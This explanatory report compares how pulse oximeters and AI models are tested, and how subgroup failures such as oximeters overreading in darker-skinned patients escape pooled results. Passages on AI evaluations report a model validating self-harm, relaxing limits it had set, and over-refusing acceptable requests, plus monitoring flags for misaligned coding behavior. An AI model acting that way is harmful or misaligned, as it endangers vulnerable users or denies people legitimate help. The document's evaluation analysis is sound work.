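# Why subgroup failures survive validation: pulse oximeters and the testing of AI behavior

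## How pulse oximeters and AI models are tested before release

A pulse oximeter, usually a clip worn on a fingertip, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining light through the skin. Hospitals rely on it, and home use grew during the COVID-19 pandemic. For decades manufacturers tested new oximeters on small groups of healthy volunteers, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the devices onto the market based on the results. According to FDA's *Review of Pulse Oximeters and Factors that can Impact their Accuracy* (2022), a December 2020 report and several later hospital studies suggested that oximeters were less accurate in patients with darker skin. Some of those patients had occult hypoxemia, meaning that their blood oxygen was low while the oximeter displayed an acceptable number.

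This is a subgroup failure, an error or harm that is concentrated in one part of the user population and hidden in the overall result. Testers can reveal such a failure with a disaggregated result, which gives the outcome for each group as well as for everyone together.

Developers of AI models face a similar problem. They also test their product on a sample, calculate overall scores, and then release it to a far more varied population. The main difference is that an oximeter measures a single quantity that has a true value, while an AI model produces open-ended behavior, and careful people can disagree about whether a given answer was good.

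### Blood oxygen and two colors of light

Every organ needs a steady supply of oxygen, and almost all of it is carried by hemoglobin, a protein in red blood cells. Oxygen saturation is the amount of oxygen that hemoglobin holds, as a percentage of the most it could hold. Healthy people usually have an arterial saturation in the high nineties. A patient whose saturation falls well below that has hypoxemia, which puts the brain and heart at risk and can occur without the patient looking very ill.

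Doctors can directly measure the true oxygen saturation of arterial blood, called SaO2, by drawing blood from an artery and running it through a CO-oximeter, a laboratory blood analyzer. But puncturing an artery is invasive, and each sample gives the value at only one moment. A pulse oximeter estimates saturation continuously without breaking the skin, and its estimate is called SpO2. Clinicians use it to decide who needs care first, to decide when to start or step up a treatment, and to keep critically ill patients within a target range, so a reading a few points too high can delay care. As of 2022, FDA had cleared oximeters only for measuring saturation and none for diagnosing hypoxemia, although clinicians use them to detect it.

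Pulse oximeters work because hemoglobin changes color depending on how much oxygen it carries. One side of the clip holds two small lights, typically red (660 nanometers) and infrared (940 nanometers), and a detector measures the light that passes through the finger. Hemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs more infrared light and less red light than hemoglobin without it, so the ratio of red to infrared light reaching the detector falls as oxygen saturation falls.

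Skin, bone, muscle and the blood in the veins also absorb light. The oximeter isolates the arterial blood by its pulse. With each heartbeat, the arteries swell and absorb a little more light, while the other tissues absorb roughly the same amount throughout. A processor calculates the ratio between the pulsing parts of the red and infrared signals. The device then converts this ratio into a percentage using an algorithm and a lookup table built from calibration data, as FDA staff members Lee, Quinn and Patel explained to an advisory panel in February 2024 in *Pulse Oximeters*.

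SpO2 is thus an inference, and it is accurate as long as a given ratio corresponds to the same saturation in the patient as in the people whose measurements were used to build the lookup table. Weak circulation, movement, nail polish and bright light can all interfere with it. The skin pigment melanin can too, because it absorbs light strongly and absorbs some colors more than others. FDA notes that when an optical device performs differently between racial groups, skin pigmentation is typically the main suspected cause, though other causes are possible.

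### The desaturation study

Manufacturers test a new oximeter with a desaturation study, in which volunteers breathe low-oxygen air while testers compare SpO2 with SaO2. FDA's 2013 guidance recommends ten or more healthy adults who vary in age, sex and skin pigmentation. These studies exclude people with more than a trace of carbon monoxide in their blood, because an ordinary oximeter does not account for hemoglobin carrying something other than oxygen.

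Staff place a catheter in an artery to draw blood repeatedly, and they fit the oximeter under test. They may warm the probe site to improve circulation and cover the probe to block stray light. Then they lower the oxygen in the volunteer's air in steps, sometimes adding carbon dioxide to keep its level in the body normal. At each step, they wait for the saturation to hold steady for at least 30 seconds before they take blood. Lee and colleagues' example schedule has five plateaus, the highest at 97 to 100% and the lowest at 70 to 77%, with five samples at each. Staff pair the SpO2 at the moment of each sample with the SaO2 that the CO-oximeter measures. FDA asks for at least 200 of these pairs, spread evenly between 70 and 100%.

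An oxygen saturation of 70 percent is far below what a doctor would tolerate in a patient. The FDA considers the risk acceptable because the volunteers are healthy and the exposure is controlled. By the same reasoning, the study excludes sick people.

Testers calculate two summary figures from the pairs. Bias here means the mean of SpO2 minus SaO2. A positive bias means that the oximeter reads too high on average, which is the dangerous direction because it makes patients look better than they are. Accuracy root mean square, or ARMS, is the typical size of the error across all readings, regardless of direction. If an oximeter reads 2 points too high on half of the pairs and 2 points too low on the other half, its bias is zero because the errors cancel, but its ARMS is 2.

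ARMS is the main pass mark. In the 2013 guidance, FDA recommends an ARMS below 3.0% for clips and wraps that shine light through the finger, and below 3.5% for ear clips and for sensors that read reflected light. FDA calculates that at an ARMS of 3%, about 68% of readings fall within 3 points of the true value, and nearly a third are off by more. Many devices do better. For example, Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reported an ARMS of 1.6% "across diverse skin tones" for a Philips sensor that FDA cleared in July 2026.

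The studies behind these figures are small. FDA examined 44 of the 420 oximeter submissions it had cleared between 2000 and 2020 and found medians of 12 volunteers per study and 24 pairs per volunteer. The smallest study had six people. All 44 required volunteers to be healthy. According to Lee and colleagues at FDA, the limitations of such a study include pooling accuracy over the whole range of saturations, omitting any analysis at the thresholds where doctors act, and lacking the statistical power to detect a difference between groups of volunteers.

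FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft that would replace the 2013 guidance, proposes a much larger test, with at least 150 participants and 3,000 pairs. It keeps an overall ARMS limit of 3% and adds a limit on how much bias may differ between three skin tone groups, so passing would also depend on subgroup results.

### 510(k) clearance

A prescription oximeter reaches the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. FDA assesses safety and effectiveness by comparing the new oximeter with the predicate, so a fault common to both may not stand out. A significant change to the sensor or algorithm requires a new 510(k).

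Some submissions involve no new study on volunteers. FDA drew a sample of 84 past submissions and excluded 32 because they had required no clinical data. Some of these manufacturers had made a well-defined change to their own device. Others relied on data from the predicate, the earlier device used for comparison, because the change did not affect the oximetry. Evidence from an older oximeter can therefore support a newer one, despite any gaps in that evidence.

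The guidance consists of recommendations, and a manufacturer may propose another approach. Most submissions also cite an international standard for oximeters. The standard describes the desaturation study in detail, but as of FDA's 2022 review, it did not specify how many people should take part or who they should be. Oximeters for sport or general wellness are generally sold without FDA review.

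### How developers test an AI model's behavior

The AI models in this report are large language models, programs that take in text and often images and write a reply. Before release, developers run behavior evaluations, which test how a model acts toward users, for example whether it refuses, flatters, misleads or harms them. They publish the results in a document called a system card. A recent example is *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards.

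Anthropic's basic safety test for AI models uses prompts in 16 policy areas, such as illegal substances and targeted violence, and in seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. One set contains requests that the model should decline or redirect, and a matching set contains requests on the same subjects that it should answer. The model replies to each prompt once, and a grader marks the reply.

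Other tests consist of whole conversations. Anthropic's policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aim and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user. A new suite covers influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. It has 16 scenarios, each producing ten conversations in which the simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose. The tested model passes a conversation only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

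Each conversation has a grading rubric for its area of risk. A model grader, which is an AI model that scores another model's answers, marks a test of political even-handedness made up of 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints. Policy experts also read transcripts and describe patterns that a percentage would not show. They found, for instance, that the new model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

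The marks then become rates. On harmful single prompts, Fable 5.1 had a harmless response rate of 94.67% (±0.73 points) without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, the rate was 99.53%. Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall against its previous model to illegal substances, so it does break down the results by topic. But the published rate pools seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts, six languages at 96% and one below 87% would produce the same 94.67%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the pooled rate would not show it.

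Results also depend heavily on the format of the test. On single prompts about suicide and self-harm, the model without a system prompt gave a harmless response 99.30% of the time. In conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% (±14 points), which rose to 94% with the consumer site's system prompt. After the experts noticed the model sometimes validating self-harm as a way of coping, Anthropic added wording to the system prompt before launch to steer it away from that.

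Anthropic tests for demographic bias with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions about people who differ in attributes such as age, race or disability. One question is whether a 78-year-old or a 22-year-old was forgetful. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is "unknown". Claude Mythos 5.1 got all such questions right, and 89.9% of those where the text did contain the answer. "Bias" here means a tendency for errors to follow social stereotypes, which is not what it means for a device. Because the benchmark varies the people in the questions rather than the users, even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the model serves a 78-year-old user as well as a 22-year-old one.

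Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. Anthropic runs most of the evaluations itself and also considers findings from outside testers it engages. It sets no minimum for the harmless response rate and instead compares the rate with those of earlier Claude models. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored nearly two points below its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic still released it, noting that the system prompt substantially reduces the problem. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also compares models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its model GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as Sol, the comparison model.

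### The two procedures side by side

The table sets FDA's 2013 recommendations, under which manufacturers tested many of the oximeters now in use, beside the tests in Anthropic's card.

| Stage | Pulse oximeter | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Healthy adults, including at least 2 people with dark skin or 15% of the group, whichever is more | Written prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages; simulated users |
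| Size | At least 10 people and 200 pairs; in practice a median of 12 people | Varies by test, for example 600 single prompts on elections and 160 conversations on influence operations |
| Pass mark | ARMS below 3.0% or 3.5%, depending on the sensor | Comparison with the developer's earlier models |
| Reference standard | SaO2 from a blood analyzer | Rubrics and graders, with experts reading transcripts |
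| Conditions | Laboratory, steady saturation, often a warm hand and a covered probe | No system prompt, or a near-final one; production safeguards switched off |
| Follow-up | Reports of adverse events to FDA | The developer's own monitoring |

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain adverse events to FDA, but FDA describes this as a passive system that suffers from under-reporting and rarely shows how common a fault is. AI developers can monitor their products directly. OpenAI runs automated monitoring for misaligned behavior wherever outside customers use Astra with tools. Anthropic states on its *Claude Fable 5.2* page that using the model, which succeeds Fable 5.1, requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring.

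A regulator clears the oximeter, whereas Anthropic decides for itself when its model is ready. Medical products that use AI are a partial exception. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI before they reach the market and monitor them afterwards.

The comparison is weakest at the reference standard, which testers treat as the truth. If an oximeter shows 94% and the blood analyzer 88%, the oximeter is wrong by 6 points. Testers have no comparable measurement for judging a model's answer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a user asked for an injection dose. The model declined to name one but gave specific details on making an injection safer. Anthropic grades such answers strictly for procedural detail, and acknowledges that many of the failed answers actively discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might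 well have passed some of them. Changing the rubric can also change the score. The new test on influence operations counts partial help toward a harmful end as harmful, and a stricter rule like this can lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed.

An oximeter's error can be measured on a single scale, as a reading that is too high or too low. A model can fail a user by helping with something harmful or by refusing something reasonable, and fixing one problem can worsen the other. For example, the consumer site's system prompt raised Fable 5.1's harmless response rate by almost five percentage points, but it also raised refusals of acceptable requests from zero to 0.34%. That increase is small overall, but the average doesn't show which users it affects.

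Finally, the samples differ because oximeters are tested on people and AI models on prompts. A volunteer in a desaturation study brings a particular skin, circulation and finger to the test, even if nobody records them. Traits such as age, dialect, disability or faith enter an AI evaluation only when a tester writes them into the prompt or the simulated user's persona.

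## What approved oximeters were found to miss

Researchers reported as early as 1990 that oximeters read too high in some patients with darker skin, but the problem drew wide attention only after a report in December 2020. There are now many studies, and much of the apparent conflict between them comes from measuring different things. Some measure bias, the average error, while others count cases of occult hypoxemia. A group can have almost no bias and still have many such cases if the error varies widely from one reading to the next.

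### Early warnings

In 1990 the physicians Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin compared oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements in 54 patients on ventilators to find out what SpO2 doctors should aim for when adjusting the oxygen supply. On average the oximeters read 3.3 points too high in Black patients and 2.2 points too high in White patients. Errors of more than 4 points were also more common in Black patients (27%) than in White patients (11%). A target of 92% reliably gave White patients enough oxygen but could leave Black patients with significant hypoxemia. A target of 95% avoided that, but some Black patients then received far more oxygen than they needed, which can also cause harm.

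Doctors therefore had a published warning with a specific number, but it received less attention over time. Twenty-five years later, *Pulse oximetry* (Jubran, 2015), a review for intensive care doctors, called a target of 92% reasonable for "Caucasian patients" and gave no target for anyone else. It included skin pigmentation in a list of limitations, between poor circulation and anemia.

Laboratory studies had similar results. Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, tested three oximeters on 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin. At a true saturation of 60 to 70%, the oximeters read an average of 3.56 points too high in dark-skinned volunteers and 0.37 points too high in light-skinned volunteers. The gap between the groups ranged from 2.35 points for a Nonin oximeter to 4.30 for a Nellcor, and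 it grew roughly in proportion to the fall in oxygen saturation. The gap was significant at every saturation level for the Nellcor, but only below 70% for the Nonin, which is outside the range FDA asks manufacturers to test.

In *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007), the same three researchers, Feiner, Severinghaus and Bickler, tested clip-on and adhesive sensors from three makers on 36 volunteers. Between 70 and 80% saturation, one Masimo oximeter read 2.61 points too high with a clip and 1.58 points too low with an adhesive sensor. Dark skin raised readings at low saturation, more so with adhesive sensors. In dark-skinned volunteers, the instruments sometimes disagreed with each other by up to 10 points.

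These experiments established the effect in healthy people under controlled conditions, but mainly at saturations so low that even an inflated reading would usually alarm a doctor. For example, a reading of 74% when the true saturation is 70% still indicates an emergency. The experiments left open whether a reassuring reading, in the low or middle nineties, could hide hypoxemia in a sick patient.

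### The 2020 hospital study

Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied that question using hospital records. They compared SpO2 readings with measurements from arterial blood drawn within ten minutes of them. One cohort consisted of adults receiving supplemental oxygen at their own hospital between January and July 2020, with 10,789 pairs of readings from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients. The other came from intensive care units at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, with 37,308 pairs from 7,342 White and 1,050 Black patients.

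They then looked only at readings where the oximeter showed 92 to 96% and counted how often the true saturation was below 88%. In the Michigan cohort this happened in 88 of 749 readings from Black patients (11.7%) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6%). In the multi-hospital cohort the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Adjusting the Michigan results for age, sex and the state of the patient's circulation barely changed them.

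The researchers also measured how well SpO2 separated low blood oxygen from acceptable blood oxygen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.84 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every Black patient's reading would not change that score, so the error in their readings can't be only a constant offset.

The study has several weaknesses. The records contained the patients' race but not their skin tone. A sick patient's oxygen level can change a good deal in ten minutes. All the patients were ill enough to need extra oxygen or intensive care, and their doctors had seen a reason to draw arterial blood.

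Critics of such studies, including Gudelunas, Lipnick and colleagues (2024) in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*, also note that oximeters and blood analyzers may report different measures of saturation. An oximeter estimates functional saturation, the share of working hemoglobin that carries oxygen. Some laboratories report fractional saturation, the share of all hemoglobin that carries oxygen, including hemoglobin disabled by carbon monoxide or a chemical change in the total. If 2% of the hemoglobin is disabled, a functional saturation of 89.5% becomes a fractional saturation of 87.7%, and an acceptable pair of readings is counted as occult hypoxemia. That would inflate the count in both groups, but it would widen the gap between them only if Black patients had more disabled hemoglobin. Sjoding's results held when the team excluded patients with high carbon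 monoxide levels.

### Other hospitals, other patients

*Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) tested two of these objections using data from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs more than 100 hospitals for US military veterans. It studied 30,039 pairs of readings taken between 2013 and 2019 from patients on ordinary wards, most of whom were receiving no supplemental oxygen. When the oximeter showed 92% or more, the true saturation was below 88% in 19.6% of readings from Black patients and 15.6% of readings from White patients. After adjustment for age, sex, diagnoses and other illnesses, the gap was 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 5.3).

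The time between paired readings didn't explain the gap. The adjusted gap was 3.7 points when the researchers kept only pairs with readings taken within five minutes of each other, and 4.6 points when they kept only those taken within two minutes.

The researchers also looked at patients who had two pairs of readings on the same day. Among those with no occult hypoxemia in the earlier pair, 2.5% of White patients and 6.5% of Black patients had it in the later one. A doctor who finds that an oximeter agrees well with a blood sample can therefore rely on it less for the rest of the day if the patient is Black than if the patient is White.

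Valbuena and colleagues also estimated that oximeters had missed an extra 573,000 episodes of hypoxemia in Black patients over the seven years. To get this figure, they applied the rates from their sample to all 54 million reassuring readings in the records. That is a large extrapolation, because doctors drew arterial blood on fewer than two of every thousand days on which a patient had an oximeter reading, and presumably chose patients who worried them.

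Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, combined five databases covering 87,971 hospital encounters, mostly in intensive care. They used only the earliest blood sample from each encounter and an SpO2 from the five minutes before it. The three research teams' results agree in direction but not in size:

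| Study | Range of SpO2 counted | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sjoding, Michigan | 92–96% | 11.7% | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| Sjoding, 178 hospitals | 92–96% | 17.0% | 6.2% | 2.7 |
| Wong and colleagues | 88% or more | 6.8% | 4.9% | 1.4 |
| Valbuena and colleagues | 92% or more | 19.6% | 15.6% | 1.3 |

Some of the spread comes from the different ranges and patients, and faulty records may account for more of it. If staff label blood from a vein as arterial, the sample looks like a case of occult hypoxemia whatever the patient's skin color. Such errors raise the rate in both groups and pull the ratio toward 1.

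The best overall estimate comes from *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* (Parr, Beech and colleagues, 2024), which pooled 15 studies with 207,464 hospital patients. Occult hypoxemia was 1.67 times as common in Black patients as in White patients (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 1.90), and 1.39 times as common in a combined group of Asian, Latino, Indigenous and other patients. The reviewers rated every study at moderate risk of bias, mainly because hospital records rarely identify the oximeter and no one controlled how staff took the readings. They still judged the higher rate in Black patients likely to be real. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* (Andrist, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2022) found a similar ratio in 1,061 children, with occult hypoxemia in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% from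 White children.

All the studies based on records may be biased by which patients had arterial blood drawn. In Wong's data, doctors drew it in 5.6% of encounters with White patients but only 2.8% with Black patients. If doctors wait until Black patients are sicker, the Black patients in the sample will have more hypoxemia of every kind, including the hidden kind. Wong and colleagues found similar severity scores in the two groups, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The laboratory studies are less vulnerable to this bias because experimenters take blood from every volunteer on a schedule, and they still show an error in the same direction.

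### Delayed treatment, organ damage and death

Wong and colleagues found that patients with hidden hypoxemia died in the hospital more often than patients without it. The rates were 20.6% and 14.7% among Black patients, and 26.1% and 15.0% among White patients. Patients with hidden hypoxemia also had more organ dysfunction a day later. These differences persisted after adjustment for age, sex and how ill the patients were when their blood was drawn, although more than half the encounters had no severity score. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* reports that a separate study of 26,603 patients also linked hidden hypoxemia to higher mortality.

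This association doesn't show that the oximeters caused the deaths. Wong and colleagues compared patients who had hidden hypoxemia with patients who had no hypoxemia, so the difference includes the harm of low oxygen itself as well as any harm from missing it. A fairer comparison would be with patients whose blood oxygen was just as low but whose oximeter showed it. In severely ill patients, failing circulation can also both spoil the oximeter's signal and make death more likely. The association appears in White patients too, so Black patients differ in these data in how often the error happens rather than in how deadly it is.

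Oximeter errors can affect treatment directly, because doctors treating COVID-19 used SpO2 to help decide who should receive oxygen and certain drugs. Parr and colleagues describe studies that linked differences in oximeter accuracy to gaps between Black and White patients in who received supplemental oxygen, dexamethasone or remdesivir. But the reviewers say only that Black patients with undetected hypoxemia "may" receive poorer treatment, and they reserve "may" for low-certainty evidence.

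Newer research suggests that oximeters can also understate the severity of sleep apnea in Black patients. Sleep clinics often count a pause in breathing toward severity only if SpO2 drops by at least 4 points. Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, found that the share of breathing events meeting this rule was 21% lower in Black than in White participants in one research cohort and 20% lower in another (Healthcare in Europe, *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026). Severity scores based on heart rate showed no comparable difference. In Black participants, the heart-rate score was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not.

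The evidence is indirect because the researchers had no arterial blood to compare with, but it fits the laboratory finding that the error grows as oxygen falls. If an oximeter is correct at 95% but reads 2 points high at 90%, a real drop of 5 points appears as a drop of 3, and the event doesn't count.

### Studies that found a small effect or none

The most important evidence on the other side is EquiOx, a study at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital designed to avoid the faults of the record-based studies. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers took SpO2 readings and arterial blood samples at the same moment from 631 intensive care patients, giving 1,760 pairs. They measured skin color with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on race, and calculated the individual typology angle (ITA), which is lower for darker skin.

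The American College of Cardiology summarized the results in *EquiOx* (2025) and *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment*. The oximeters mostly read too low, by a median of 1.7 points, and did so in every skin tone group. The underestimate was smaller in patients with dark skin, but the adjusted difference between dark and light skin was only 0.5 points. Reading too low is the safer error, so on their face these results look much better than those of the 2020 study.

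Despite that average, one reading in five was too high, and this happened more often in patients with dark skin. The ARMS was 3.9%, above the FDA's 3% limit for finger clips. The study also had few chances to observe the failure that matters most. *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, a set of interim slides by Hendrickson, Bickler and colleagues covering 479 patients, reports that most blood samples had a saturation above 90%. Only 14% of the final group, about 88 people, had dark skin. Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the study, has called for larger studies with more dark-skinned patients and more low readings.

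*Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation* (Martin, Johns and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 18 prospective clinical studies, nine of which reported no inaccuracy related to skin tone. The largest of the nine had 400 participants in Australia and New Zealand, but only one had dark skin, so the study could compare only light with medium skin. Another study, of 295 adults in a US emergency department, found no difference in accuracy, but the oximeters more often functioned poorly in patients with darker skin.

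In Brazil, Barros, Pinheiro and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, tested three oximeters on 100 patients and found no statistically detectable link between skin tone and error. When they measured color on the back of the hand, they estimated that two of the three devices read about 2 points higher in very dark skin than in light skin, four times the difference in EquiOx. The confidence intervals ran from nearly 1 point lower to almost 5 points higher. When they measured color on the fingertip, the estimates were about 1 point in the opposite direction, also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study is too limited to distinguish a harmless device from a harmful one, because it included only ten patients in its darkest category and none with a saturation below 85%, and it excluded patients with poor circulation in the fingers.

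The Brazilian team did find a clear effect of age. Each additional year of age raised the reading by 0.05 to 0.06 points relative to the true value, or about 1.5 points over 30 years. They suspect that older patients' poorer circulation is the cause. Age can therefore also lead to subgroup failures, but it has had far less attention than skin color.

The manufacturer Masimo announced that its oximeter had produced no occult hypoxemia in 50 intensive care patients (Shryock, 2025, *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones*). The device may well be better than most, but 50 patients are too few to rule out a failure that occurs in a few percent of readings.

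### How the results fit together

A small difference in bias can produce a large difference in occult hypoxemia. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 87%. The oximeter must read at least 5 points too high to show a reassuring 92% or more. If its errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points, this happens about 5% of the time. If the average error is one point higher, it happens about 9% of the time.

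*The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* (Shi, Goodall and colleagues, 2022) combined eight studies and found that oximeters overestimated oxygen saturation by an average of 1.11 percentage points in people with dark skin (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 1.93). The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) has observed that laboratory studies confirm a bias, but not one as large as Sjoding's data suggest. Part of that discrepancy arises because a modest shift in the average can nearly double the number of dangerous errors.

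A wider spread of errors has the same effect. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* tabulates a study of patients under anesthesia in which the average error was close to zero in both groups, at −0.2 points in White patients and +0.6 in Black patients. The standard deviation was 6.3 points in White patients and 9.1 in Black patients, and occult hypoxemia was more common in the Black patients.

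An oximeter's error also depends on the patient's true oxygen level. Barros and colleagues found that each one-point drop in saturation added 0.31 to 0.54 points of overestimation. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026), a study of five home oximeters in English intensive care units, likewise found that the devices overestimated low saturations and underestimated high ones. A study of mostly well-oxygenated patients will therefore find that oximeters read too low on average, as EquiOx did, even if the same devices read too high in the few patients who are short of oxygen.

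Results also depend on the device. The early experiments found differences of several points between brands, and even between two sensors on one oximeter. Valbuena and colleagues had no information on brands, so their result is an average over whatever the hospitals had bought. A good result for one model therefore doesn't contradict a bad result for another. Blood flow also varies between studies. It was low in most of the EquiOx observations, whereas the Brazilian study left out the patients in whom it was worst. Low flow combined with dark skin appears to be especially troublesome.

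Finally, the studies classify skin as dark in different ways. In the Brazilian sample, 79 of the 100 patients described themselves as White, yet the colorimeter placed 65 of the 100 in its brown or dark categories, so at least 44 patients were in both groups. If pigment causes the error, comparing such a population by race would mix affected and unaffected patients in each group and understate the difference. A comparison by race can also overstate the effect of pigment if Black patients in a given hospital system are sicker or have poorer circulation for other reasons. In EquiOx, both Black race and dark skin were associated with a higher chance of a reading that was too high.

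## Who was in the test and how groups were identified

A test can't reveal a failure in people it leaves out, and it can miss one in people it includes if the testers sort them into the wrong groups. Studies of pulse oximeters had both faults. Tests of AI behavior can have them too, although a missing group is much easier to add when it consists of prompts.

### A quota of two

FDA's 2013 guidance recommends testing an oximeter on ten or more healthy adults. At least two of them, or 15% of the group if that is more, should be "darkly pigmented". The median study in FDA's review had 12 volunteers, so a typical manufacturer could satisfy the recommendation with two darkly pigmented volunteers. *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the 2025 report of a Lancet Global Health commission, points out that two people are too few to detect a difference caused by pigmentation.

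The 15% share came from US census data on race, as FDA explained to its advisory panel in 2024. FDA had no equivalent figure for skin tone in the recommendation, so it used data on race to set a quota for skin tone. A proportional quota is also an odd choice for a safety test, because it keeps a small group small in the sample even though detecting an error in that group takes as many observations as detecting the same error in a large one.

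The international standard for oximeters, ISO 80601-2-61, was even weaker. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* describes the 2017 edition as requiring observations from only ten people, with no requirement on skin tone, while FDA found that it set no number at all. Either way, a manufacturer could meet the standard without testing anyone with dark skin. The standard did require manufacturers to disclose the volunteers' skin color, age and gender in the documents supplied with the device, so a careful buyer could have noticed a gap in who was tested.

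The standard changed in April. The third edition, ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), requires more participants and a more even spread of skin pigmentation. Manufacturers must also calculate how much the device's bias varies with pigmentation. A 2025 draft set a minimum of 24 participants, including six from the three darkest categories of a ten-shade scale and six from the lightest categories, according to *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*.

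Skin tone has had most of the attention, but these samples also leave out other people. FDA recommends that volunteers vary in age, yet they are often young. Mastrototaro, Leabman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of a Wearable Ring in Controlled Hypoxia*, tested their company's oximeter ring on 11 people aged 22 to 34, after excluding anyone who smoked or had obesity, diabetes or asthma. Many patients who need an oximeter are decades older and have one of these conditions. Testing only volunteers in their twenties would not reveal the age effect that the Brazilian study found.

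Newborns are a more extreme case, because the accuracy figure for their sensors can come entirely from adults. The FDA accepts adult tests for these sensors because accuracy is hard to establish in newborns. For a new or significantly changed sensor, it also recommends taking some blood samples from newborns, but mainly to check that the sensor fits and works safely.

### What counted as dark skin

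Neither the 2013 guidance nor the 2017 standard specifies how to decide whether a volunteer has dark skin. FDA found that the studies manufacturers submitted for 510(k) clearance used only subjective judgments of skin color. Since 2013, most of those studies sorted people into two or three groups, such as light, medium and dark, without a standard color chart. A manufacturer one volunteer short of its quota could count as dark someone another laboratory would have called medium.

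Researchers have used several other ways of describing skin, which the table lists roughly from the least to the most quantitative.

| Method | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | How people identify themselves | Covers a wide range of skin tones |
| Descriptive words | An observer's choice of light, medium or dark | No shared definition of the words |
| Fitzpatrick scale, six types | How skin burns and tans in the sun | Its designer didn't intend it as a color scale |
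| von Luschan scale, 36 glass tiles | The closest color match | Subjective; an anthropologist made it to classify races |
| Monk scale, ten shades | The closest match among standardized colors | Still depends on an observer |
| Individual typology angle (ITA) | Lightness and yellowness from a color meter | Varies across the body; disputed cutoffs |

Race is the most convenient label because hospital records already contain it, but it is a poor guide to a particular person's skin tone. In the ring study, four of the 11 volunteers had dark skin on both the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales; three described themselves as African American and one as Asian. Two other Asian volunteers had skin tones in the middle of the range. A tester who used race to fill the quota for dark skin would have missed one of the four. Reporting a single result for "Asian" volunteers would also have averaged over people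 whose skin absorbs very different amounts of light.

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the Fitzpatrick scale to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and a proper assessment consists of questions about burning and tanning. Oximeter researchers commonly used it as a color chart instead. They compared a volunteer's face with six printed patches and wrote down the nearest type. Nobody had standardized the patches, so the colors varied from one published chart to the next.

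### What a color meter showed

An observer's impression can be replaced with a measurement. A color meter records L\*, the lightness of the skin on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white), and b\*, its position between blue and yellow. ITA is the angle

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*) × 180/π.

Skin with an L\* of 65 and a b\* of 15 has an ITA of 45°, which is light on the usual scale. If L\* falls to 35 and b\* stays the same, the ITA is −45°, which is dark. Dermatologists commonly classify skin as dark when its ITA is below −30°.

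In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, Leeb, Auchus and colleagues (2024) used ITA to check whether the old way of filling the quota had worked. They ran desaturation studies on 34 healthy volunteers at the University of California, San Francisco, and tested each oximeter on some of them. Staff first rated every volunteer in the customary way, by matching the forehead to a Fitzpatrick chart found online and printed on a color laser printer. They then measured ITA at nine places on the body.

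The volunteers for all 11 devices met FDA's recommendation by their Fitzpatrick ratings. When the researchers defined dark skin as an ITA below −30°, the same volunteers fell short of it for nine of the devices. A manufacturer could have submitted any of those nine studies and reported in good faith that it had tested enough people with dark skin.

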